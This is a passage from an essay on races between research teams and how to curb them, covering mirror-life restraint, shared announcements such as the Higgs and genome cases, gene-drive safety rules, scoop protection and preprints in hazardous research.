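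Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. Participants at the Manchester meeting in September 2025 broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism, but they could not agree on which earlier steps to forbid. The US National Academies held a workshop the same month. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the workshop's participants discussed and is not a consensus recommendation from the Academies.

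Funders could act without waiting for agreement on the details. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, two American organisations that support science, have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Scientists who doubt the argument about immune systems therefore still have a practical reason to avoid the subject.

UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. In February 2026, a Chinese and an American policy organisation jointly called for national and international safeguards. This was a useful sign because each country might otherwise fear that the other would go ahead. In March, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called for clear limits well before mirror life becomes feasible, and warned that further progress could make it cheaper and allow more people to attempt it.

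None of these statements has legal force. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties now because they take a long time. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that people were discussing a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on what mirror DNA companies may make and sell. As of early December, no country seems to have adopted a law specifically against mirror life.

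Some scientists are also preparing in case restraint fails. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to detect mirror organisms by the light they give off. Early detection might limit the damage, but Glass has said that he and his co-authors on the *Science* article could not think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

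### What would test the restraint

Scientists have so far agreed not to make a mirror cell, which nobody can yet make. A mirror ribosome would test their restraint much sooner. It would be useful, editors at any leading journal would probably want to publish the work, and nobody has agreed not to make one. A second laboratory that learned Zhu was close might well hurry to beat him. Laboratories could then race to make one component after another, each for a respectable medical purpose, while all sincerely opposing the creation of a mirror organism. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that some of the lines scientists might draw "are being eroded right now".

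A cheaper way to make mirror bacteria would test the restraint differently. At present, anyone who tried to make one would need a lot of money and several kinds of expertise, so they would have to persuade a funder and recruit colleagues, any of whom might object. If a small team could do it alone, whether it happened would depend on the most optimistic team in the world, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The signers' reputations would have little influence on a team that did not need their grants or approval.

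In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass worries that a future drug company might promise to build "mirror life that is completely safe" and ask everyone to trust its containment. Such a company would have investors to repay and perhaps patients waiting for a drug. It could also point to real safeguards, which the signers could not do for a microbe designed to spread uncontrolled.

Adamala hopes mirror life will become something no self-respecting scientist will touch, and in mid-2025 she cited human embryo editing as an example. That same year, American companies were raising money to edit embryos for pregnancies.

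## Joint announcements and simultaneous publication

While mirror-image bacteria were still a distant goal, biologists could agree not to make them. Rivals who are close to a result can instead make a joint announcement, releasing their results at the same time and sharing the credit. Naturalists did this in 1858, and geneticists, physicists and astronomers have done it since. In 2015 two groups that had competed over gene drives, a potentially hazardous technique, published safety recommendations together.

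### What a shared finish requires

Rivals have to find each other before they can agree to announce or publish together, which is hard in a secretive field such as structural biology. Contacting a rival is also risky, because a team reveals how close it is to a result and may get nothing in return. A go-between whom both teams trust can reduce this risk.

The teams then have to agree on a date, and the leader gives up more than the follower by doing so. Suppose the two papers' total credit is 100 and one lab has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first. Scientists in Hill and Stein's survey expected the winner to get 71 and the loser 29. With those shares, the lab's expected credit is about 67 if it keeps racing. With the measured shares, 56 and 44, it is about 55. A tie gives the lab 50. The leader would therefore want the joint announcement to raise the total credit by about a third if it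 believes the survey figures, or by about a tenth if it knows the measured ones. Such an increase is possible because two independent results are more convincing than one. The leader might also accept a tie to avoid a public quarrel.

The second result adds the most evidence if the team behind it hasn't seen the first. Scientists who know a rival's result may unintentionally adjust their own analysis until it agrees. Someone therefore has to know enough about both projects to set a shared date, without revealing either team's results to the other's analysts.

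Both papers also have to be ready on the agreed day. If one is late, the team writing it may rush, or the other team may have to wait while a third team publishes. If one team breaks the agreement and announces early, the other cannot get the lost priority back.

A deal to share credit encourages care only if the teams make it early enough. They can take their time if they agree at the start, but a deal made in the last few weeks removes only the rush to finish.

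### Darwin and Wallace in 1858

On 18 June 1858 Charles Darwin received an essay from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia. Wallace had worked out a theory of evolution by natural selection very like the one Darwin had sketched in 1842, expanded in 1844 and never published. "So all my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed," Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that day. He noted that Wallace "does not say he wishes me to publish", but planned to offer to send the essay to a journal. Wallace later recalled that he had asked Darwin to show the essay to Lyell if it seemed important enough.

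A week later, in a letter to Lyell of 25 June 1858, Darwin asked whether he could still honourably publish his own sketch. He said he would "far rather burn my whole book" than have anyone think he had behaved badly. He could prove he had the idea first, because he had sent a summary to the American botanist Asa Gray the year before.

Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker made the arrangement. On 1 July they presented extracts from Darwin's manuscripts, followed by Wallace's essay, to the Linnean Society of London. Darwin had let them use his manuscripts as they saw fit. Nobody asked Wallace, because a letter would have taken months to reach him. Lyell and Hooker were both Darwin's friends, and nobody represented Wallace. By the time he said he was pleased with the result, he could no longer refuse.

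The arrangement took 13 days. It hurried Darwin, who had worked on his theory for two decades and published *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Wallace did not know he had a rival, so there was no quarrel to end and hardly a race. The arrangement mainly protected Darwin, whose theory might otherwise have appeared in print first under Wallace's name.

### The human genome in 2000 and 2001

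By the late 1990s two projects were trying to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Francis Collins led the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort by laboratories in several countries. Craig Venter led the research at Celera Genomics, a company that sold access to its data. The public project split the DNA into pieces of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each belonged before reading it. Celera skipped the mapping and used a powerful computer to put much smaller fragments in order.

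The rivalry between the public genome project and Celera became bitter, and Ari Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's part of the public project, tried to settle it. In an interview published by the American genome research institute (NHGRI, 2019), he describes an early attempt at a mostly symbolic agreement with Celera. British partners objected, and Harold Varmus, then head of NIH, stopped it. Another attempt at collaboration collapsed over how to publish and share data, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome rivals make up*.

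Patrinos then invited Collins and Venter to his house for pizza and beer. They met four times, starting on 7 May 2000. Collins had wanted the heads of his sequencing centres to approve any talks, but Patrinos told him that this would guarantee failure. Patrinos thought advisers on both sides wanted to keep fighting until one man had beaten the other. He believes he may have been the one to suggest a tie.

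On 26 June 2000, Collins and Venter appeared together at the White House. Their joint announcement was partly for show. Neither side had finished, some scientists thought the announcement premature, and one competitor had a clear lead, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. Venter said at the event that he and Collins would try to publish simultaneously later that year (White House transcript, 2000). Their papers came out in February 2001, the public project's in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*.

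The deal came too late to slow the sequencing. It mostly ended the quarrel, though it may also have improved the papers by giving both teams time to analyse their drafts. An earlier truce might have done some harm. Patrinos says the Department of Energy's laboratories had been doing very little sequencing until Venter gave them a "swift kick in the pants", and that he had encouraged Venter's challenge partly for that reason.

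The Wellcome Trust, which paid for much of the British work, felt excluded and betrayed by the Americans. Patrinos suspects that people at the Trust tried to sabotage the event until the last moment, but he is not neutral. He had arranged the secret meetings and found the British scientists' distrust of private companies comical. The partners had some reason to be angry, because Collins was negotiating over work that they had also done.

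### The Higgs boson in 2012

The two teams that found the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in the 1960s, both worked at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Their experiments, ATLAS and CMS, study the collider's proton collisions. By December 2011 both had seen hints of a new particle at about the same mass.

Knowing where to look made it easier for the physicists to fool themselves. Physics World explains that both teams therefore analysed their 2012 data blind. They tuned their methods on mass ranges they had already ruled out and kept the interesting range hidden. CMS fixed the rules for revealing its results before taking that year's data and followed them on 15 June, according to CERN Courier.

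Fabiola Gianotti of ATLAS and Joe Incandela of CMS updated each other almost daily but did not tell their own teams what the other had found. In CERN's *Higgs announcement seminar on 4 July 2012*, they recall that only they and the laboratory's director, Rolf Heuer, knew both teams' results. Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered* adds a handful of senior managers. Either way, very few people knew enough to coordinate the announcement, and the thousands who did the analysis could not copy the other team.

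CERN brokered the deal and could insist on it because both teams depended on its collider. Its governing council decided in June that any news should come from CERN. CERN chose 4 July because it was the last day that would let both team leaders still reach a major conference in Melbourne. Each team then reported a signal that chance alone would produce less than once in three million tries. They submitted their papers together on 31 July, according to the Swiss Physical Society's *New heavy boson discovered by the LHC experiments*.

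This joint announcement did not slow the work. Gianotti and Incandela describe people working around the clock and checking results until days before the seminar. A shared deadline can rush researchers as much as a rival can, although neither team had to fear that the other would announce first while it ran an extra check. The teams had no public quarrel to settle, and the main benefit of the arrangement was probably keeping their analyses independent.

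The arrangement at CERN did not cover physicists at the Tevatron, a rival collider in Illinois. Astronomy's *CERN experiments observe particle consistent with long-sought Higgs boson* (2012) reports that they released their own results just before the CERN seminar. Their evidence was weaker, so CERN still got credit for the discovery, but a stronger Tevatron result could have claimed it first.

### The pulsar timing results of 2023

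Pulsars are dense, spinning remnants of stars whose radio pulses arrive so regularly that astronomers can use them as clocks. Gravitational waves that stretch and squeeze space over years should make these pulses arrive slightly early or late, in a pattern correlated across many pulsars. Astronomers need more than a decade of measurements to detect this pattern.

Several groups were searching for a background of gravitational waves. The North American group, NANOGrav (2023), had more than 190 members by itself. In 2020 and 2021, the European, North American and Australian groups reported a promising signal that did not yet show the expected pattern.

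The International Pulsar Timing Array, a consortium of these groups and an Indian one, arranged what it called the 3P+ agreement in about 2021. Each group would analyse its own data, then check the others' work before publication. The review took almost six months, according to IPTA (2023). All four groups published on 29 June 2023, along with a Chinese group that was only an observer in the consortium.

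Of the four deals, this one most clearly delayed publication to allow more checking. The groups agreed to it well before they had their final results, so none had to give up its claim to a finished discovery. The deal was also easier to keep because no newcomer could collect a decade of data in six months. It would be harder to keep in a field where an outsider could do the experiment in a fortnight.

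Although the groups published on the same date, readers could still see whose evidence was strongest. *Comparing recent PTA results on the nanohertz stochastic gravitational wave background* (Agazie, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the groups had found evidence "at varying levels" and had made different choices in their models. A group using the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa was not part of the release, though the consortium planned to add its data later. The consortium's account is naturally favourable and does not mention whether any member wanted to publish sooner.

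### Gene drives and the recommendations of 2015

A rushed announcement about pulsars or the Higgs boson would not have endangered anyone outside these projects. Gene drives are closer to the hazardous research that a race might make more dangerous. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring, but a gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of them inherit.

In the CRISPR version, scientists insert DNA that contains the instructions for CRISPR's cutting protein and its guide. When an animal inherits this insert from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the insert. The animal now has two copies, so almost all its offspring inherit one, and the process repeats in them.

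Suppose each fly leaves two offspring that survive to breed, and one fly carries a new gene. If half its offspring inherit the gene, there will still be one carrier on average after ten generations. If 97 per cent inherit it, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.94 each generation and reaches about 750, as long as the gene does no harm and most mates lack it. A gene drive, which biases inheritance in this way, might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but one escaped insect could also alter a wild species. *Harnessing gene drive* (2017) warns that small groups may now be able to make such changes on their own, which is the situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises.

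Kevin Esvelt, who later warned about mirror life, worked out how to make gene drives with CRISPR in George Church's group at Harvard. He and his colleagues published the idea and the safeguards it would need in July 2014, before they had built any. They then made gene drives in yeast, using a version that would not spread easily in the wild.

Valentino Gantz, a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, and his adviser, Ethan Bier, came to gene drives while looking for a quicker way to make mutant fruit flies for a study of wing veins. Begley writes in *Gene Drive Gives Scientists Power to Hijack Evolution* that Gantz worked alone behind five sets of locked doors and kept the flies in a tube inside a tube inside a box. On 28 December 2014, nearly all the new flies hatched yellow, the colour he had tried to spread. He and Bier sent a paper to *Science* three days later, according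 to the journal's *‘Chain reaction’ spreads gene through insects*.

Three days is very fast, but scientists with such a striking result might hurry even without a known rival. Esvelt had spent weeks contacting everyone he thought was working on gene drives, but he had never heard of Gantz or Bier, so he could not have made a deal with them.

A reporter sent Church the unpublished paper. Esvelt and Church were horrified that it barely discussed precautions, according to Splinter's *This scientist is trying to stop a lab-created global disaster*. Esvelt says in *A single escaped organism is all it’ll take…* that the paper was meant as a guide for other laboratories, and that Gantz and Bier agreed to add the missing warnings. This account comes mostly from Esvelt. Bier thought his containment was sound, and told Begley that the flies were "not some kind of monster that can't be confined".

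The two groups disagreed about whether locked doors and tubes were enough. Esvelt feared that other laboratories would copy the method less carefully, so he preferred to build safety into the DNA as well, for example with a split drive. A split drive puts the gene for the cutting protein elsewhere in the genome, where it is inherited normally. The rest of the drive can spread only in animals that also have that gene, so it should die out after an escape.

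Esvelt and Bier then led an effort to write common rules, which took months of argument. The result, *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* by Akbari, Bellen and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in July 2015. Its 27 authors included people from every major group known to be working on gene drives, according to the Wyss Institute's *Safeguarding Gene Drives*.

They admitted that they still disagreed about which precautions were necessary. As a compromise, they recommended at least two strict forms of confinement whenever possible, without insisting on a particular pair. If locked doors and a split drive each fail independently once in 100 cases, both should fail together once in 10,000. A laboratory could use a single form if its biosafety authorities judged the risk acceptably low. The researchers also advised laboratories to send each other DNA or instructions instead of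 live animals that could spread a drive.

Both groups had already reported their first gene drives before this agreement, so neither had to give up priority. It was not a joint announcement of a discovery, and no neutral broker arranged it. Four of the signers were inventors on patent applications from Harvard or the University of California, but the rules would burden both groups about equally. The rules may have slowed later experiments a little, though nobody seems to have measured this. Akbari and colleagues acknowledged that they could not speak for all researchers, and they had no way to punish anyone who ignored the rules.

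### Disclosing plans before experiments

Esvelt wanted rivals to find out about one another before an experiment. In June 2016 he and two colleagues launched a website, Responsive Science, where competing scientists could post their plans for other experts and the public to criticise. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology That Messes with Evolution* (2016) quotes him as saying that openness is "more efficient and frankly more fun". He also thought it would prevent laboratories from needlessly repeating each other's work. Before starting laboratory work on his own plan to make mice resistant to Lyme disease, Esvelt discussed it with residents of Nantucket.

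A rival could read a disclosed plan and carry it out first. Esvelt told On the Media that the publicity around his mouse project protected him, because it would "look bad" if somebody else did it. He conceded that this would be harder for the next scientist. An unknown student who posted a good idea would get much less protection. Disclosure could also speed up a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

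Fil Randazzo of the Gates Foundation, which paid for some of Esvelt's research, doubted that it was practical to put every idea to "some kind of Web vote". Delay also risks lives, since malaria kills about half a million people a year. The neuroscientist David Gurwitz instead wanted technical details of gene drives kept confidential, in case somebody misused them. Esvelt thought a careless accident much more likely than an attack, and argued that people could not monitor an altered species unless they knew which one it was. He seems to accept that openness has limits, since he gave a talk with Church and Nathan Labenz called *Open until dangerous*, and he first discussed mirror life privately.

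Esvelt did not expect many scientists to disclose their plans without outside pressure. He suggested that funders publish the proposals they receive, and he also considered using patents. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) reports that he hoped to deny gene drive technology to laboratories that would not work openly. A law professor said this could work, but that Esvelt might have to sue. Universities mostly ignore patents when they do basic research, so enforcing one against them would have broken with custom.

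According to Esvelt, most scientists responded to his plan with "Okay, so long as everyone else is too". If they meant it, this problem is easier than the two-lab example, where a lab gains by breaking the norm even if its rival keeps it. A rule that binds everyone would be enough for scientists who would gladly be open if others were. But no major funder, journal or patent holder seems to have made full advance disclosure a general condition of gene drive research. The US National Academies left it out of their 2016 recommendations, to Esvelt's disappointment.

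### Deals that failed

All these examples ended in an agreement, which is why people remember them. They cannot show how often rivals approach each other and fail to agree, or whether the teams that did agree would have behaved well anyway. A useful comparison would have to include races in which someone sought a deal and failed to get one.

The genome race offers a small comparison, because early attempts at an agreement between the two sides failed and the last one succeeded. Patrinos credits the success to informal meetings that kept out advisers and partners who might have objected. But by May 2000 both sides were nearly ready to announce a draft and were tired of bad publicity. They had less to gain from fighting on, so an ordinary negotiation might also have worked by then.

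A clearer failure came in the Navier–Stokes dispute, when Tristan Buckmaster refused OpenAI's offers. The two sides had no go-between like Patrinos. OpenAI had also finished its proof before their main conversation, so a deal could have changed who got the credit but not how anyone did the mathematics.

The Protein Data Bank might supply more cases, because rivals may have arranged some of the near-ties that Hill and Stein left out of their study. Researchers could ask those teams whether and when they had made a deal, then compare the quality of their structures with the quality of those from ordinary races. They would also have to ask the losers of ordinary races whether they had ever proposed a deal, because the archive does not record rejected offers.

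## Scoop protection and preprint dates

A joint announcement works only if rivals find each other and agree on terms. A journal can reduce the disadvantage of finishing second by offering scoop protection, which requires no contact between the teams. Several biology journals now offer it, and some accept a preprint as proof of when a team had its result.

### What the journals promise

Marder (2017), in *Beyond scoops to best practices*, writes that many scientists know someone who, for fear of being scooped, published before doing all the necessary controls. The biology journal eLife has always disregarded rival papers that come out while it is reviewing a manuscript, but this helps only teams that have already submitted.

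EMBO Press, which publishes the journals of a European organisation of life scientists, went further in 2016. According to The Publication Plan (2016), it began to count scoop protection from the day a team posts a preprint, provided the team submits the paper within four months.

PLOS Biology also protects teams that have not posted a preprint. Its editorial *The importance of being second* (2018) gave scooped authors six months to submit after a rival published or posted a preprint. The editors argued that two teams independently reaching the same result supported it better than a later, often costly replication attempt. All PLOS journals had the policy by 2020, according to PLOS's *Making strides in research reporting* (2021).

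The current terms differ slightly from the originals. PLOS's *Complementary Research* allows the journal to extend the six months if the authors posted a preprint of the same manuscript during that time. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* requires the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first and rules out preliminary "placeholder" studies. EMBO Press now promises to disregard papers that appear after a team's preprint or submission, and its short policy statement mentions no four-month limit.

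Review Commons, a service that arranges peer review before authors choose a journal, applies the four-month rule across all its partner journals. It had 17 partners in July 2021, according to EMBO (2021), and now has 27. Authors who don't know which partner will take their paper can therefore count on the same protection from each. The protection doesn't cover rival papers that share authors with the protected one.

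None of these policies guarantees publication. They remove one reason for rejection, and the paper still has to satisfy the reviewers.

### Which papers each rule saves

Suppose a team publishes a result on 1 June without having posted a preprint. The table shows whether each rule would protect a rival team with the same result.

| Second team's preprint | Second team's submission | Protection from submission only | Four months from preprint | PLOS's six months |
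|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 May | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April | 15 July | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 January | 15 July | No | No | Yes |
| None | 15 October | No | No | Yes |
| None | 15 December | No | No | Only if the editors agree |

PLOS's rule protects every paper here that the four-month rule protects. A team that posts a preprint before its rival publishes, and submits within four months of posting, will submit no more than four months after the rival's publication. But the four-month rule gives scientists a reason to post early, and it stops them from posting a sketch and relying on it for years. Under PLOS's rule, the protection period can also start when a rival posts a preprint. If the rival had posted one on 1 February, the October paper would have been too late for protection.

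Six months of scoop protection is enough for a team that has nearly finished, but probably not for many of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study who were still working on their data when a rival's structure came out.

### Sample sizes in a simulated race

In 2021 Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan published a computer simulation of scientists competing to publish first. Tiokhin describes it in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* The simulated scientists differ mainly in how much data they collect for each study. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect but takes longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first.

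Each generation of simulated scientists tends to copy the most successful members of the one before, so whatever sample size earned the most rewards becomes more common without anyone calculating the best one. When the first to publish gets most of the reward, samples shrink over the generations, and they shrink more when competition is stronger. The research becomes less reliable even though nobody in the model intends to do poor work.

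Larger rewards for second papers reduced this effect, because a scientist who took longer had less to lose. Higher start-up costs, the time or money that every study requires whatever its size, also reduced it. Suppose, for example, that each observation takes a day and setting up a study takes ten days. A study with 20 observations then takes 30 days and one with 80 takes 90, so a scientist who runs the smaller studies can finish three times as many. If setting up takes 100 days, the studies take 120 and 180 days, and the scientist running smaller studies finishes only one and a half times as many. Requiring scientists to register the plan of every study in advance could have a similar effect. Faster journal decisions might instead encourage small studies.

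In the model, larger rewards for negative results, which report that an effect was not found, led to smaller samples. Small studies often miss real effects, and these false negatives earned the same reward as correct ones.

A reviewer of the team's first submission called the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". That is fair for the link between priority and small samples, since the model rewards speed and large samples take longer to collect. The result about negative findings is less obvious. The simulation shows that the case for scoop protection is logically consistent, but not how much the policy would change a real laboratory. In Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, Tiokhin called scoop protection "no panacea" and said it was not enough to produce a reliable literature. The policy makes slow work less risky, but it does not increase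 the reward for a careful paper over a careless one.

### A guessing game with a rival

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested how people respond to a rival. They showed 260 Arizona State University students grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue. The students uncovered tiles one at a time and guessed which colour was more common, then moved on to another grid. They earned 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

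A student who has uncovered six yellow tiles and one blue has about an 88 per cent chance of being right to guess that most of the tiles are yellow, if all arrangements are equally likely. Uncovering more tiles improves the odds but takes time. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier solo player and earned nothing for a guess if that player had already guessed correctly.

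In one version of the game, students could uncover a tile every second. In the other, they had to solve an arithmetic problem before each tile, so they could also get ahead by working faster. Competition led them to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid in the first version and 3.1 fewer in the second, and made them about 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly in both. Students showed no evidence of solving the problems faster when competing.

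Tiokhin and Derex fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so they could not pick out a favourable result afterwards. But unlike scientists, the students in their game could not switch to a less crowded question or work longer hours, and their rivals were recordings of people who had not been racing. In Hill and Stein's survey, structural biologists who imagined a rival still planned nearly as much checking as without one, so the game may exaggerate how much evidence scientists would give up.

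The experiment supports the claim that races encourage hasty conclusions, but it did not test scoop protection, because no version rewarded a correct guess that came second. Adding such a reward would be an easy way to test the remedy.

### Do scientists rush less?

No study seems to have measured whether scientists rush less under these policies. PLOS's *The importance of being second*, a later post about extending the policy to its other journals, says that the scooped papers its editors considered were thorough and of high quality, but it doesn't say how many there were. Editors also see only the papers submitted to them, so they cannot easily tell whether the authors would have hurried without the policy.

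Scientists cannot rely on the protection if they do not know about it. *Worried about scooping?* (2022), by an author at the Sainsbury Laboratory in Britain, says that surprisingly many biologists seem unaware of it. This is one scientist's impression, but it suggests that advertising the policy might help. The 17 journals in Review Commons in 2021 did not include *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, so a team hoping to publish in one of those could not count on this promise.

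The Protein Data Bank could provide better evidence. Journals adopted scoop protection in different years, so researchers could check whether laboratories took longer over their structures after the journals they usually publish in adopted it.

### Preprints as proof of priority

Physicists have long accepted a preprint as a claim to priority. According to EMBO, Paul Ginsparg, who helped launch the preprint server arXiv in 1991, said that scooping "can't happen" in physics for this reason. Biologists were slower to adopt preprints. In *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology*, Vale (2015) found them unsure whether posting would protect their credit or help a rival take it. The main biology server, bioRxiv, received 888 preprints in 2014, compared with 97,517 for arXiv.

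Vale tried it with his own article, which he sent to bioRxiv and the journal *PNAS* on 10 July 2015. The preprint was online the next day, while the journal's reviews and decision arrived on 21 August. Many more biologists now have to post their work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder, has fully enforced its preprint requirement for its scientists since January 2026, according to *2025 year in review*.

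*On the value of preprints* acknowledges that a richer laboratory could repeat an experiment described in a preprint and publish first. This seems uncommon. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a bioRxiv survey in which about 2 per cent of respondents said they had lost priority or their choice of journal because they posted a preprint. However, scientists who were too worried to post could not have had that experience.

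Preprints also let a team that hears about a rival rush out a manuscript overnight, whereas a journal would take months to publish it. In 2020 eLife made clear that its scoop protection also applied when a rival posted a preprint before a team submitted its own paper. The journal wanted to keep people from posting too early, according to *Publishing in the time of COVID-19*.

### The embryo models of June 2023

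The contest of June 2023 was over models of human embryos. Scientists grow these models from stem cells instead of a fertilised egg. The models resemble an embryo in its second week, which is hard to study because a real embryo has by then burrowed into the womb. Many countries forbid growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, but it was unclear whether these rules covered the models.

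Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, of Cambridge and Caltech, described her team's human embryo model at a conference in Boston on 14 June. DW's *Future humans born in a Petri dish?* reports that The Guardian announced "synthetic human embryos" the same day, before any paper was available. Jacob Hanna's team in Israel responded with a preprint, and Zernicka-Goetz's team posted its own a few hours later, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions to the two preprints on models of human embryos* (2023). On 27 June, *Nature* published her paper alongside a similar one from Berna Sozen's laboratory at Yale.

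The Center for Genetics and Society's *Journalistic Hype of Investigator Hype?* calls Hanna's preprint "too well timed to be coincidental". The geneticist Lluís Montoliu also thought Hanna was reacting to his competitor, Zernicka-Goetz, but considered his behaviour normal. Montoliu noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) that Zernicka-Goetz had submitted her manuscript to *Nature* on 14 November 2022, seven months before she posted it. Hanna had presented his work at a meeting in Japan in March 2023.

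Both teams had therefore done much of the work well before June, and their visible race that month was only to make it public. The developmental biologist Alfonso Martínez Arias praised Hanna's preprint as sound and rigorous but found the structures in Zernicka-Goetz's disorganised and the methods poorly explained. He has patents on a related kind of embryo model, so he is not a neutral judge. Even if he was right, the June race cannot have caused the faults of a manuscript written months earlier, though an earlier, less visible race might have contributed to them.

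The rush in June may have done more harm to public discussion. Martínez Arias worried that the publicity had started a debate about the ethics of embryo models too early and might hurry it. If Zernicka-Goetz had posted her preprint in November, she would have had a public date and no reason to rush. Her submission to *Nature* also had a date, but outsiders could not see that date until the paper came out.

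### Hazardous work and quick screening

A preprint establishes priority by making the finding public, which is a serious drawback if the finding is dangerous. Preprint servers screen submissions, but according to EMBL, a European laboratory that requires its scientists to post preprints, papers often appear within a day after a brief quality check, without peer review. Vale describes an initial screening that removes plainly unscientific papers, and he relies on scientists' concern for their reputations to discourage poor work.

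Neither safeguard is well suited to hazardous research. A dangerous paper may be excellent science that improves its authors' reputations. A server can turn away a paper that looks dangerous, but a day gives the screeners little time to consult specialists. The American biosecurity board took about two months to give its first advice on the 2011 bird flu papers. If Fouchier and Kawaoka had posted preprints to secure their priority, anyone could have copied the methods before the board began its review.

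Review Commons can reject a manuscript on biosecurity grounds. But since July 2023 it has reviewed only papers that are already public as preprints, so a rejection would come too late to keep a method secret. A funder that requires preprints creates the same problem unless it makes exceptions for hazardous work.

PLOS's rule suits such research better because its scoop protection starts the day the journal receives a paper and does not require a preprint. Editors and outside experts could then take time to assess the risks without the authors losing priority. Scientists who want public proof of the date could post a hash of the paper instead of the paper itself.

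### Could protecting second place prevent breaches?

Scoop protection should also weaken the incentive to break a safety rule. A journal that accepts second papers lowers w, the winner's share in the two-lab example, which lowers the threshold (w − ½)V that a sanction has to exceed. The simulation and the guessing game did not test this effect, since they measured how much evidence people collect and included no safety rule.

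If protection put every scooped paper in as good a journal as the paper that beat it, Hill and Stein's citation gap would shrink to about 4 per cent and w would fall to about 0.51. With V at 100, the threshold would be about 1, compared with 21 under the shares that scientists expect. Actual policies will fall well short of this because they cover only some journals and many scientists may not know about them.

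Such a policy might have helped in the insulin race of 1977. Under PLOS's rule, the San Francisco team could have waited for a permitted plasmid and still had six months to submit its paper if Harvard had published in the meantime. The rule would not have protected the team's patent or its value to companies. It also would not have mattered much to He Jiankui, who could announce the first edited babies without a journal.

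Six months of scoop protection may also be too short to cover a moratorium. If a lab broke a year-long pause in the first month and published in the second, the protection would run out before the labs that kept the pause could start again. Journals could leave an agreed pause out of the six months, though none seems to have promised to.

Scoop protection could even add to the risk from dangerous experiments, because it gives a lab that might have given up after losing the race a reason to finish. Repeating the work is a useful check when the result is a protein structure, but a second lab making a dangerous virus is another place from which the virus could escape. Protection could be limited to teams that had followed the safety rules, but journals would usually have to take the teams' word for it, as *Science* did with the insulin paper of 1977.
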